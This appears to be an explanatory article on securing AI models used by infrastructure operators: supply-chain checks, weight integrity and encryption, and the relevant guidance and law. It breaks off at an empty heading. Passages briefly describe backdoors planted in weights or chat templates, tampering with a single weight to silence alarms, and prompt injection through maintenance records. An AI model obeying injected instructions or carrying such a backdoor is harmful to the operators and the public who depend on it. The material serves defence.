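# Securing AI models in critical infrastructure: supplier checks, model validation, signing, encryption and control of the weights

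## AI models in infrastructure and the ways they can be attacked

Operators of power grids, waterworks, railways and telephone networks can buy or download AI models that someone else trained and run them on their own equipment. To secure such a model, an operator checks where it came from and how it behaves, makes sure nobody alters it afterwards, and controls who can read or copy it. Most of the techniques come from ordinary software security. They need adapting because a model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that nobody can interpret by reading them, and because a wrong output can damage equipment or endanger the public.

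A US statute of 2001 defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The US government recognises 16 sectors. *Critical infrastructure sectors*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists energy, communications, transport, dams and water among them. Private companies own much of this infrastructure.

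### Information technology and operational technology

Infrastructure operators use information technology (IT) to handle data such as email, bills and personnel records, and operational technology (OT) to monitor and control physical equipment. In a water network, for example, a sensor measures the level in a tank, and a controller compares the reading with a target and starts or stops a pump. When equipment is spread across a region, operators add a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which collects readings from remote sites at a control centre, shows them to staff and sends back new targets.

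NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) compares OT with IT in detail. Office staff can restart a frozen server with little planning, but many OT processes run continuously, so operators must plan an outage days or weeks ahead. OT equipment often lasts 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for IT equipment. A newly bought AI model may therefore exchange data with a controller that is a decade older and has no spare memory for encryption, error logs or password protection. Software updates also take longer in OT because both the vendor and the operator need to test them first. NIST also states that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable."

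OT was once hard to reach from outside, because it ran on specialised hardware and had no connection to other networks. Operators have since adopted standard computers and internet protocols, and attackers now target these systems. The trade article *Number of ICS/OT Cyber Incidents Raises Alarms* reports on a 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. In the survey, 21.5% of organisations had suffered a cyber incident in their control systems within the past year, and 40.3% of the incidents caused downtime. A company that sells protection for such systems sponsored the survey.

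### Where AI runs: the Purdue levels

Engineers often describe an operator's networks with the Purdue Model, whose levels run from the physical equipment (Level 0) to the business offices (Levels 4 and 5). In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance that gives examples of AI at each level. The table below condenses these examples and adds an illustration from a waterworks.

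| Level | Equipment | At a waterworks | Example AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators that move or switch something | Flow meters, valves | The devices supply data for training predictive models or for spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers, remote terminal units | The controller that starts a pump when a tank runs low | Small pre-trained models detect local anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
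| 2: local supervisory | SCADA systems, operators' screens | The control-room display for one plant | Models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Historians (databases of past readings) | Readings from every pumping station | Models predict maintenance needs and give operators recommendations |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate systems | Billing, maintenance records | Language models and AI agents help with office work; other models analyse IT and OT data together, for instance to detect threats |

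Predictive models, which turn measurements into a forecast or a score, are the most common type at Levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which generate text in reply to written questions, mostly run at Levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data that the operator has exported from the OT network. Predictive models suit the lower levels because they can be small enough to run on modest hardware, and their output is a number that engineers can compare with a limit. Language models need far more computing power, and their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. They can also produce plausible but false statements. CISA and ASD's ACSC conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

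The level also roughly indicates how much time people have to catch an error. At Level 1, a wrong output can change the state of a machine before anyone notices. At Level 4, an employee normally reads the output and decides what to do with it, but this helps only if the employee can check it.

It is uncertain how many operators already run such models, but the water sector seems to have moved slowly. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* (2023) reported that 12 of 49 randomly sampled large US water utilities had used some form of AI, mostly in experiments or partial models. Most of the others had plans, or possible plans, to use it within five years. Yet WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (August 2026), a trade survey of 100 professionals, still described AI adoption as "almost nonexistent". The survey covered only the upkeep of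 pipes, pumps and plants, but that is the part of a utility's work that includes predictive maintenance.

### An invented water utility and its two models

The following utility is invented. It supplies a region from several treatment plants and pumping stations, and it has decided to acquire two models.

The utility buys a pump-failure predictor, a file of 20 megabytes (MB), from the vendor of its pumps. The predictor runs at Level 3 and reads vibration, temperature and other measurements from the historian to estimate which pumps are likely to fail in the coming weeks. The utility also downloads an open-weight language model from a public website. Anyone may download the weights of such a model, which are the learned numbers that determine what it computes. This model has 70 billion weights and runs on a server in the business network, at Level 4. Maintenance staff use it to search years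 of repair records by asking questions in plain English.

The predictor can report trouble in a healthy pump or miss a failing one. False alarms lead the utility to replace parts too early, and after enough of them the staff stop paying attention. If the predictor misses a failing pump, the pump may break down in service. Water Online's *How AI-Powered Predictive Maintenance Is Reducing Downtime In Water Treatment Plants*, a trade article, notes that one unexpected failure of a high-capacity pump can interrupt treatment. If supply then failed, the damage would spread beyond the utility, because firefighting and hospitals depend on water, as CISA's *Water and Wastewater Systems Sector* notes. CISA and ASD's ACSC name only premature replacement as the risk in their own worked example, a predictor for an industrial generator, but for a water pump a missed failure is the more serious error.

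The language model controls no equipment, and many of its mistakes would only waste time, but some could be dangerous. If a technician asks how colleagues isolated a pump before its last repair, the answer might omit a valve or invent a step, and a technician who relied on it could open a pipe under pressure. The utility therefore needs a rule that staff check any safety step against the original procedure.

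### The parts of an AI component

The utility will handle each model as a file, but a file of weights computes nothing by itself. An AI component is the trained model together with the code, configuration and data processing that it needs to run. A drastically simplified pump predictor shows what the parts are. It takes two readings and calculates:

failure score = 0.8 × vibration + 0.3 × temperature − 2.0

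A score above zero raises an alarm. The numbers 0.8, 0.3 and −2.0 are the weights. The form of the calculation (multiply, add, subtract) is the architecture, which programmers express in code. Preprocessing converts the raw sensor signals to the scale the formula uses. The alarm threshold of zero is part of the configuration. The runtime is the software that loads the weights and does the arithmetic, along with the libraries, operating system and processor underneath it.

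With a vibration reading of 4 and a temperature reading of 2, the score is 1.8 and the alarm sounds. If someone changes the first weight from 0.8 to 0.2, the score falls to −0.6 and the alarm stays silent. A preprocessing error that divides the vibration reading by four produces the same score, although the weights are unchanged. Raising the threshold to 2 in the configuration also keeps the alarm silent. The program does not crash or display an error in any of these cases.

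A real weight file contains the same sort of numbers in much larger quantities. A computer produces these weights during training, adjusting them over many examples until the model's outputs are close enough to the desired ones. In the common safetensors format, the file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each block of numbers with its name, numerical type, shape and position, and the numbers follow as raw bytes, as the docs.rs documentation describes. The format has no place for executable code, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, although other formats do. Someone who opened the file would see only block names and numbers, with no rule such as "warn when vibration rises".

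A model's file size depends on how many weights it has and how many bytes each one takes. The language model's 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes (GB). The predictor's roughly five million weights, at four bytes each, take up 20 MB. The language model's file is 7,000 times as large, but the predictor's output determines whether a crew goes out to a pump.

A language model's behaviour also depends on parts other than its weights. A tokenizer cuts text into pieces and replaces each piece with a number. A chat template, a small program, arranges the user's question and any standing instructions in the format the model learned in training. Developers often distribute these parts and the weights in one package. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can change a model's behaviour by editing the template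 without changing any weights. An inventory that names only the weight file is therefore incomplete. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries recommend that suppliers also record an AI system's datasets, software, infrastructure and input preprocessing, including the type of tokenizer (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026).

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists use three properties to describe what they protect. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something. Integrity means that nobody has improperly altered or destroyed it. Availability means that people can reach and use it when they need it. All three apply to the utility's predictor. The vendor's competitors should not obtain it, its weights should be the ones the utility approved, and it should be running when the maintenance team plans its week.

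NIST puts the confidentiality and integrity of data first in IT, but in OT it puts human safety first and protection of the physical process second. It adds that even momentary downtime may be unacceptable in OT. The priorities differ because a billing system outage delays bills, while water keeps flowing into a treatment plant after its computers stop.

On 6 January 2025, a power failure during a winter storm shut down the SCADA system at the waterworks in Richmond, Virginia, and the basement flooded because valves could not close automatically without power, according to WaterISAC, through which water utilities share security information. The flood disabled filters and pumps. State investigators found that the plant had not properly maintained its backup systems, including batteries, Virginia Business reported. About 230,000 residents had to boil their water, according to WSLS's *‘Completely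 avoidable’: VDH report on Richmond’s 2025 water crisis released* (2025), and the City of Richmond lifted its advisory only after five days. The region lost its drinking water although nobody had attacked the plant or stolen or falsified any data, and no AI model was involved.

Anyone who adds a security control to OT should consider what happens if the control fails or blocks something by mistake, which depends on what the model does. If a check wrongly prevents the utility's predictor from starting, crews can go back to inspecting pumps on a fixed schedule. An altered predictor that keeps running is worse, because staff continue to trust it. Integrity therefore matters more than availability for this model, since the priority is the safety and availability of the water supply. A Level 1 model that keeps a machine in a safe state is different, because stopping it may be dangerous unless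 conventional automation or a person can take over at once.

Confidentiality usually ranks last in OT, but it still matters. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that network diagrams, asset inventories and safety documentation stay useful to attackers for a long time. The maintenance records that the language model searches may well include such material.

### Three attacks on a model

A model can already be harmful when it arrives. Guidance on AI supply chains from ASD's ACSC (2025) describes packages with malicious code that runs when someone loads them, and training data or weights that an attacker has manipulated. Some manipulations make the model less accurate overall. Others install a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports experiments that installed backdoors through sparse changes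 to the weights of finished models. The utility is more exposed through its language model than through its predictor, because anyone can modify an open-weight model and publish the result. A known company supplies the predictor under contract, but that company may have built it from downloaded parts. As ASD's ACSC notes, hashes and digital signatures confirm only that data matches what the source published, so they cannot reveal changes made before publication.

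An attacker can also alter a good model after the operator has tested and approved it. The attacker might be an intruder on the server, an employee with legitimate access, or someone who has taken over the vendor's update channel. They can change the weight file, the preprocessing, the configuration or the values in memory while the model runs. In the simplified predictor, changing one number was enough to silence the alarm. The original test results apply only to the version the operator approved.

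Copying is a different kind of attack because it leaves the operator's model unchanged. The pumps keep running, the predictions stay correct, and the utility may never learn of the theft. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and its partners, calls weights "a particularly critical component to protect" because they embody costly computing, training data and technical refinements. That argument applies to the vendor's predictor but hardly to the language model as downloaded, which a thief could get free from the same website. Either model needs more protection if the utility trains it further on its own data, because the weights can retain information about the plant. A thief can also use a stolen predictor to prepare another attack, by feeding it thousands of invented sensor readings until some combination makes a failing pump look healthy.

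The attacks call for different defences. Encrypting the predictor's file makes a stolen copy useless without the key, but does not remove a backdoor that was already there. A digital signature reveals changes made to the file after signing, but does not stop anyone from reading it. An intruder may also combine attacks by copying the predictor, studying it elsewhere and returning to change a single weight.

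A model can produce wrong outputs even if nobody has tampered with it. An attacker can falsify the sensor readings that the predictor receives, or hide instructions in a maintenance record that the language model then follows, a technique called prompt injection. The predictor may also become less accurate without any attack, for example if the utility installs a type of pump that was absent from the training data.

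## Which controls are required by law and which are advice

Some defences against these attacks are legal duties, some appear in technical standards, and many are only advice. Regulators can penalise organisations that break the laws covering them. A technical standard is voluntary unless a contract or a regulator makes it compulsory. Operators can choose not to follow advice without penalty.

The same control can appear in guidance, in a standards catalogue and in law. NSA and its partners advise operators to encrypt stored weights. NIST's catalogue of security controls includes protecting stored information, which a customer can require by contract. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to protect the confidentiality of data that their products store. But few laws mention models or weights, and most apply to a model file only because it belongs to a product or network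 they already regulate.

### Guidance from the cybersecurity agencies

The NSA published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in April 2024 with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It is for organisations that run someone else's AI system on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially where the system is valuable and the threat is high. It excludes organisations that only use AI systems deployed by others. The water utility runs both of its models itself, so the advice applies. It would not apply if the utility sent its sensor readings to the pump vendor's cloud service and received failure scores in return, even though the utility would depend on the same weights.

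The AI supply-chain guidance covers that arrangement too. ASD's ACSC published it in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. NCSC-NZ's page on the revision, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists data, models, software, hardware and third-party services as parts of the supply chain. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) states that the revision added advice on assessing the integrity of the supply chain, quarantining and testing data, and testing a model's performance. The same document warns readers not to treat the material as legal advice.

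The OT principles of December 2025 are aimed specifically at critical infrastructure owners and operators. CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote them with the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US put their names to all three publications, so an operator in any of those countries can treat them as its own government's advice. An operator can't be fined for ignoring that advice, but after an accident an investigator might well ask why it did.

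### NIST's control overlays

NIST Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls, each with a code. US federal agencies must use it, while other organisations adopt it by choice or because a contract or regulator requires it. An organisation normally starts from a baseline, a ready-made selection of controls for a system of low, moderate or high impact.

An overlay adapts that selection to a particular technology or setting. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* says overlay writers can pick controls from the catalogue, modify them, add advice and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. For example, under the catalogue, organisations choose how often to scan for vulnerabilities. In an outline of an overlay for predictive AI, NIST (2026) proposes scanning when the system goes into use, after significant changes to the model, and otherwise at intervals that reflect the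 risk.

The outline, published in January 2026, has two use cases, and the first is predictive maintenance. An organisation analyses sensor data to predict equipment failures, generates work orders automatically and updates the model according to the maintenance that proved necessary. This closely matches the utility's pump predictor. (The other use case is the screening of job applicants.) Four of the controls in the outline correspond to protections that the utility needs:

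| Control | Protection | For the pump predictor | State of the text in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-06, Least Privilege | Authorisation | Each person and program gets only the access it needs | Advice specific to AI drafted |
| SC-28, Protection of Information at Rest | Confidentiality | The utility encrypts the stored weight file | Proposed by title only |
| SI-07, Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity | Integrity | The utility checks the file for unauthorised changes | Proposed by title only |
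| SR-04, Provenance | Provenance | The utility keeps a record of the model's origin and changes | Proposed by title only |

For AC-06, NIST suggests giving the training process, the service that runs the model and the monitoring software separate identities, and limiting each to specific data, model files and computing resources. In the other three entries, NIST treats encryption, integrity and provenance as relevant to predictive AI, but the entries do not yet include guidance on applying them to weights. The provenance control, SR-04, is not in any of NIST's standard baselines, so a utility that had implemented a whole baseline would still have to add it.

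#### Is "moderate impact" the right assumption?

The outline assumes a moderate-impact AI system in an organisation that has already implemented the moderate baseline. Under the federal standard FIPS 199, a failure of a moderate-impact system could cause serious harm, but not death or life-threatening injury. If a failure could plausibly cause either, the system is high-impact.

A moderate rating may be right for the pump predictor if the utility has spare pumps and conventional alarms that would limit the damage from a missed failure. That rating is hard to defend for a Level 1 model that keeps a machine in a safe state. Operators of critical infrastructure should therefore rate each model by its worst plausible consequence instead of accepting the outline's assumption. NIST asked reviewers for comments on this point and intends to revisit it.

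A higher rating brings stricter controls, some of which need care in OT. The high baseline includes an automatic response to integrity violations, such as shutting a system down when its software has changed. NIST also lists this control as a candidate for the overlay. The control would suit the predictor but could be dangerous for the Level 1 model. The candidates also include fail-safe procedures, which an operator would need to design before switching on any automatic shutdown.

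#### Delays and a change of name

The overlay is late. According to Digital Health Insights, NIST originally expected to publish its first draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The January outline moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026, and set 2027 for completing the whole series. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), still offered only the outline after an update on 20 October, so the draft had apparently not appeared by then. NIST's *Comment & Save the Date Now!* announced the release of a preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile, a broader document that applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI.

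*Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order of 29 September 2026, requires US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" and "AI". NIST therefore renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS but left its earlier publications unaltered. The new name does not mean that the project's scope has changed. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order does not change existing legal definitions. An operator searching for US guidance now needs to use both terms.

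### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. Many of the heaviest apply to high-risk systems, which under Annex III include AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, revised the AI Act's definition of a safety component. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that a component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. If the water utility were in the EU, it would be debatable whether its predictor qualified. The vendor sells it for planning repairs, which is not a safety purpose, but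 a missed failure could interrupt the water supply. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends partly on the vendor's instructions and sales materials, so a brochure that promised to protect the public from outages would strengthen the case for calling the predictor high-risk. The language model would probably fall outside that category as long as it only searched old repair records.

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout its life. The system must resist attempts by outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, its security measures must also address manipulated training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause errors, and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not specifically require a digital signature, a hash or an encrypted weight file. The provider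 chooses measures that fit the risk. Once European technical standards are ready, the provider can use them to show compliance.

These duties fall mainly on the provider, in this case the predictor's vendor. The utility would be a deployer, with lighter duties such as following the instructions, monitoring the system and keeping its logs. It could become a provider by making a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which the Act defines as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Retraining the predictor on the utility's own readings might count as a substantial modification, unless the vendor had planned for it.

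Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless someone puts them into service as high-risk systems. If the utility built its own safety system around the downloaded language model, it could be the provider and would then have to show that the system complied.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus came into force on 27 July. It moved the date for Annex III systems, including those in critical infrastructure, to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the Omnibus's aims as reducing the regulatory burden and dealing with acknowledged difficulties in implementation.

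For infrastructure, the Act defines a serious incident narrowly, as a "serious and irreversible disruption" of its management or operation. An outage like the one in Richmond, which ended after several days, might not count as irreversible even if a high-risk AI system had caused it. Serious harm to health, property or the environment would count separately.

### EU rules for operators and manufacturers

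The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors that include energy, transport and drinking water, whether or not they use AI. Each member state implements it through its own laws. Article 21 requires proportionate measures on supply-chain security, the purchase and maintenance of systems, backups, encryption and access control. A model file is part of the operator's information systems, so these duties cover it. If the utility were in the EU and large enough, it would have to consider who supplied the predictor and who could change it, even if the AI Act did not class the predictor as high-risk. It would also have to send an early warning of any significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

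The Cyber Resilience Act regulates manufacturers of connected hardware and software. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, on a tighter timetable than before (Woollacott 2026, *Cyber Resilience Act*). The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. They cover planning, design, development and maintenance, according to the European Commission's summary (quoted in Tsai 2026, *Cyber Resilience Act*). Products must protect stored data, programs and configuration against unauthorised changes, and manufacturers must list the main software components.

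This should cover a pump predictor sold as a software product, including the weights inside it. It is less clear whether the Act covers a weight file on its own, because the Act defines software as computer code and weights are numbers. Someone who publishes an open-weight model free of charge and outside any commercial activity would also generally not have the manufacturer's duties. If the vendor places a product on the EU market before 11 December 2027, the main duties apply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, so the utility cannot count on this law to secure a predictor it buys in 2026.

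### Grid, water and UK rules

In North America, the strictest of these rules apply to the electricity grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the high-voltage network. These standards are compulsory for the companies they cover, and US regulators can impose fines. They focus mainly on equipment whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. A model that helps balance the grid in real time could meet this test. One that forecasts weeks ahead probably would not, although many of the rules could still apply if it shared a protected network with equipment that did.

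NERC requires grid operators to keep a record of the software installed on their more important systems, authorise changes, and check the source and integrity of new software where the supplier provides a way to do so. It wrote these rules with operating systems, applications and patches in mind. It is unclear whether a new weight file counts as software if the program that loads it stays the same. An operator that treats the file as data could replace a model without the checks required for a minor software patch.

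The CIP standards do not cover water. US federal law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their electronic systems, but it sets no detailed controls. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to examine cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Several states and two water associations challenged this in court, and the agency withdrew the requirement that October. A US version of the invented utility could therefore skip most of the controls in the agencies' guidance without breaking a federal cybersecurity rule.

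In the UK, regulations from 2018 require large water suppliers to take proportionate security measures and to report incidents that significantly affect the continuity of their service. This reporting duty doesn't cover an intruder who changes the predictor's weights without disrupting supply. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend reporting to significant incidents that compromise a system's security without immediate disruption, with a first notice due within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Utilities could then have to report this kind of tampering if they noticed it.

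The Bill is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Bill is due back in the Lords on 7 December. RPC's *Cyber_Bytes* reports that ministers will settle many details later through secondary legislation, including the baseline security requirements, the duties of critical suppliers and the threshold for a significant incident. A government amendment of 19 October is meant to help officials learn how AI-related security incidents occur and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. That amendment also depends on later legislation.

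### Should the controls be compulsory?

One argument for binding rules is that an operator does not bear all the harm its failures cause. If a water utility saves money by skipping a check and the water stops, residents, hospitals and fire services suffer much of the loss. The utility therefore has less reason to spend on security than the public would like.

Appeals for voluntary action have had mixed results at best. Fewer than 15 companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large UK-listed companies, signed the British government's Cyber Resilience Pledge when it launched in July 2026, although ministers had written to all of them, according to Martin in *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan*. This is only indirect evidence about infrastructure, since the index covers companies of all kinds. In November 2026, a House of Lords committee that examined national resilience found that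 the Bill would not introduce the necessary security standards, and it urged ministers to widen the rules and give regulators the resources to enforce them, according to Martin (2026) in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*.

The US relies more on offering help. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation to make AI, including model weights, a critical infrastructure sector. The designation would give AI companies access to federal incident response, security software and threat intelligence, often for free. Such help depends on agencies that operators know and trust. CISA co-wrote two of the three guides, but the White House left it out of public discussions about its new AI task force. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts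 its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

Voluntary guidance can be updated faster than law. The Australian agency and its partners revised the supply-chain guidance within five months, while the British Bill has been in development for more than five years. A law that prescribed a particular scanner or file format could be out of date before it applied. Binding rules also accumulate. Flack (2026) writes in *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze* that many security chiefs are dealing with overlapping British and European regimes. A small utility may have nobody to spare for this work. In OT, a uniform rule can be dangerous if it forces an operator to install a control that interrupts a physical process.

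These are good reasons not to write technical details into law, but weaker reasons not to require a result. NIS2 and Article 15 mostly take the second approach, requiring proportionate security and leaving the choice of measures open. That seems the better approach for AI in infrastructure, especially if the law also requires operators to report tampering that has not yet caused an outage. But an operator and an inspector may disagree about what is proportionate. Detailed standards could settle many of these disputes, but NIST's overlay is still an outline, and a regulator judging how the utility protects its weights has little more than voluntary guidance to rely on.

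## Checking the supplier and the origin of a model

Whatever the law requires, an operator has to decide whether to let a model into its network. That decision depends largely on the model's provenance, the documented origin of the model and every change to it. For the utility's predictor, the record should show who trained it, what data they used, which earlier model they started from, and who later converted or repackaged it.

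Provenance differs from the supplier's reputation and from the integrity of the model file. A pump vendor can have an excellent reputation and still not know where its contractor found the original model, and an unaltered file can still come from an unknown source. A well-documented model can also be harmful. For example, the vendor's complete and accurate records may show that it trained the predictor only on surface-mounted pumps, in which case the predictor may miss failures in the utility's submersible pumps.

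The utility can use the record to decide what to check now and, later, to see whether a newly discovered flaw affects its model. Developers often build a model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training it further for a narrower task, and the new model can inherit the old one's weaknesses. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that hostile prompts designed against a base model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed against unrelated models. It also cites a method of detecting backdoors that works less well without the base model's weights. An operator that doesn't know which base model was used can't look up its flaws or make full use of such a test.

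### Decisions before choosing a supplier

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to ask first whether they need AI or whether an established technology would do. The utility could set a fixed vibration limit for each pump and raise an alarm when a reading exceeds it. That rule needs no training data, and an engineer can understand it completely. But it may give little warning, whereas a predictor that combines several measurements might warn weeks ahead. The predictor is worth buying only if the extra warning justifies the extra equipment, upkeep and exposure to attack.

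In the agencies' worked example, a utility writes down its goals for a generator-failure predictor in advance. The system should detect possible failures 30 days ahead, cut downtime by 25% and cut maintenance costs by 15%. False alarms must be rare, and data collection may use no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth. With these figures, the utility could reject an impressive product that does not meet its needs and later check whether the one it bought was working.

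NSA and its partners recommend that the person accountable for an organisation's cybersecurity should also be accountable for the security of its AI. Otherwise the maintenance department might buy the predictor as pump equipment, and the security team might not hear of it until after an incident. The agencies also want operators to document the threats, the possible consequences and the risk they accept. For example, the utility might tolerate a missed failure at a station with a standby pump, but not at one that is a hospital's only source of water.

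The same guidance tells operators to require a threat model from the system's main developer. A threat model describes what attackers might want, how they could get in, which defences the developer has built and which it leaves to the customer. Its assumptions may be the most useful part. If the developer assumes that every reading in the historian is genuine, but the utility's remote stations send readings over an unprotected radio link, the utility has found a gap that it must close itself. Nobody is obliged to supply a threat model for the free language model, so the utility's staff may have to write one.

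### The chain behind the pump predictor

The utility buys the predictor from one company, but several others may have shaped it. An invented but plausible chain looks like this:

1. A research group trains a general model of machine vibration and publishes the weights on a model hub, a website for sharing models.
2. A data company sells recordings of pumps, some of which later failed.
3. A contractor downloads the general model and fine-tunes it on the recordings.
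4. A software firm converts the result into a file format that the vendor's program can load.
5. The pump vendor adds the preprocessing and the alarm threshold, and sells the package to the utility.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it inherits another model's weights before further training or other adaptation, but not if it reuses only the architecture or code. By this definition, the predictor derives from the research group's model, whatever name the vendor sells it under.

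The utility has a contract only with the vendor. The vendor can question the contractor, the data company and the software firm, because it or its contractor pays them. But the contractor downloaded the original model from a research group that gave it away and owes nobody an explanation. The utility therefore depends on whatever the group chose to publish, and may never learn which recordings went into the original training. The conversion is also a weak spot, because anyone who rewrites the file could change the weights, and the firm may treat the job as routine and keep no record.

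The weights hold some evidence of descent. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a language model assigns to its training text, and models derived from it should inherit that increase. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* uses this effect to infer which models descend from which. The method is intended partly for customers that outsource fine-tuning and want to confirm that the contractor started from the agreed base model and that later updates still descend from it. *modelDNA* (2026) compares samples of the weights. It counts at least ten papers from 2024 to 2026 in which signs of descent survived changes such as fine-tuning or merging with another model. Its method is designed to miss a match rather than make a false accusation, so a negative result is only weak evidence that two models are unrelated. These tests also require specialists and access to the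 weights, and a method built for language models may not work on a small pump predictor, so the utility would do better to ask the vendor for test results than to attempt the tests itself.

### What an AI bill of materials records

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a structured list of the models, datasets and software that make up an AI component. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), which many software suppliers already provide. If researchers find a flaw in a base model or a software library, an operator with these lists can search them for it instead of contacting every vendor.

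CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with agencies from more than a dozen countries, sets out 17 fields for all software, including AI. Eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, dependencies, hash and the algorithm that produced the hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if any byte of the file changes. The other nine fields describe the SBOM itself, including its author, date, signature and the tool that generated it. If the utility generated its own SBOM by scanning the predictor, the utility would be the author and the vendor would still be the producer. The vendor's own SBOM could be more informative, because a scan cannot show how the training data was collected.

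The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group added voluntary elements for AI in May 2026 and arranged them in seven clusters:

- Metadata covers the list itself, much as in an ordinary SBOM.
- System-level properties cover the parts of the system, the data flowing between them and any outside services.
- Models covers each model's producer, version, hash, architecture, training, limitations and lineage, which means the models it descends from.
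- Dataset properties cover where the data came from, what it contains, how sensitive it is and under what licence its owner released it.
- Infrastructure covers the libraries, runtime and hardware that the system needs.
- Security properties cover protective measures, certifications and known vulnerabilities.
- Key performance indicators cover measures such as uptime and resistance to manipulation.

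Suppliers usually write the list in one of two formats, SPDX or CycloneDX, which both people and programs can read. A proposed mapping in *Minimum Elements*, a software developers' discussion, labels a model in CycloneDX as "machine-learning-model" and a dataset as "data". A shortened, invented entry for the predictor might contain the following:

| Field | Invented entry | Use to the utility |
|---|---|---|
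| Author of the list | Example Pumps Ltd | Shows whom to ask about errors |
| Model and version | Pump-failure predictor 3.2 | Distinguishes this release from earlier ones |
| Producers | Example Pumps Ltd; Example Analytics (fine-tuning) | Reveals the contractor |
| Lineage | Fine-tuned from General Vibration Model 1.0 | Allows a search for flaws in the base model |
| Hash | SHA-256: 7c41…e09b | Ties the entry to one exact file |
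| Fine-tuning data | Readings from 3,100 surface-mounted pumps | Warns that submersible pumps are missing |
| Base model's training data | Unknown | Marks where the trail ends |
| Data flow | Reads the historian; sends usage statistics to the vendor | Exposes an outside connection that needs approval |

CISA asks list authors to distinguish between details they do not know and details they are withholding. Buyers may treat a list as incomplete if its author withholds essential details. When nobody can identify a component's producer, the author should state that its provenance is unknown. In the invented entry, the utility could press a vendor that withheld the source of the base model's data, but a vendor that does not know the source cannot disclose it.

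Suppliers should issue a new list with every release, since an old one may describe a different model. Even a signed list may be wrong if its author was mistaken or dishonest. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says that a list is not enough by itself and that operators need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance* suggests that water utilities also use the list to find out which external services an AI system depends on and which of its models or datasets may contain sensitive information.

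### How complete real documentation is

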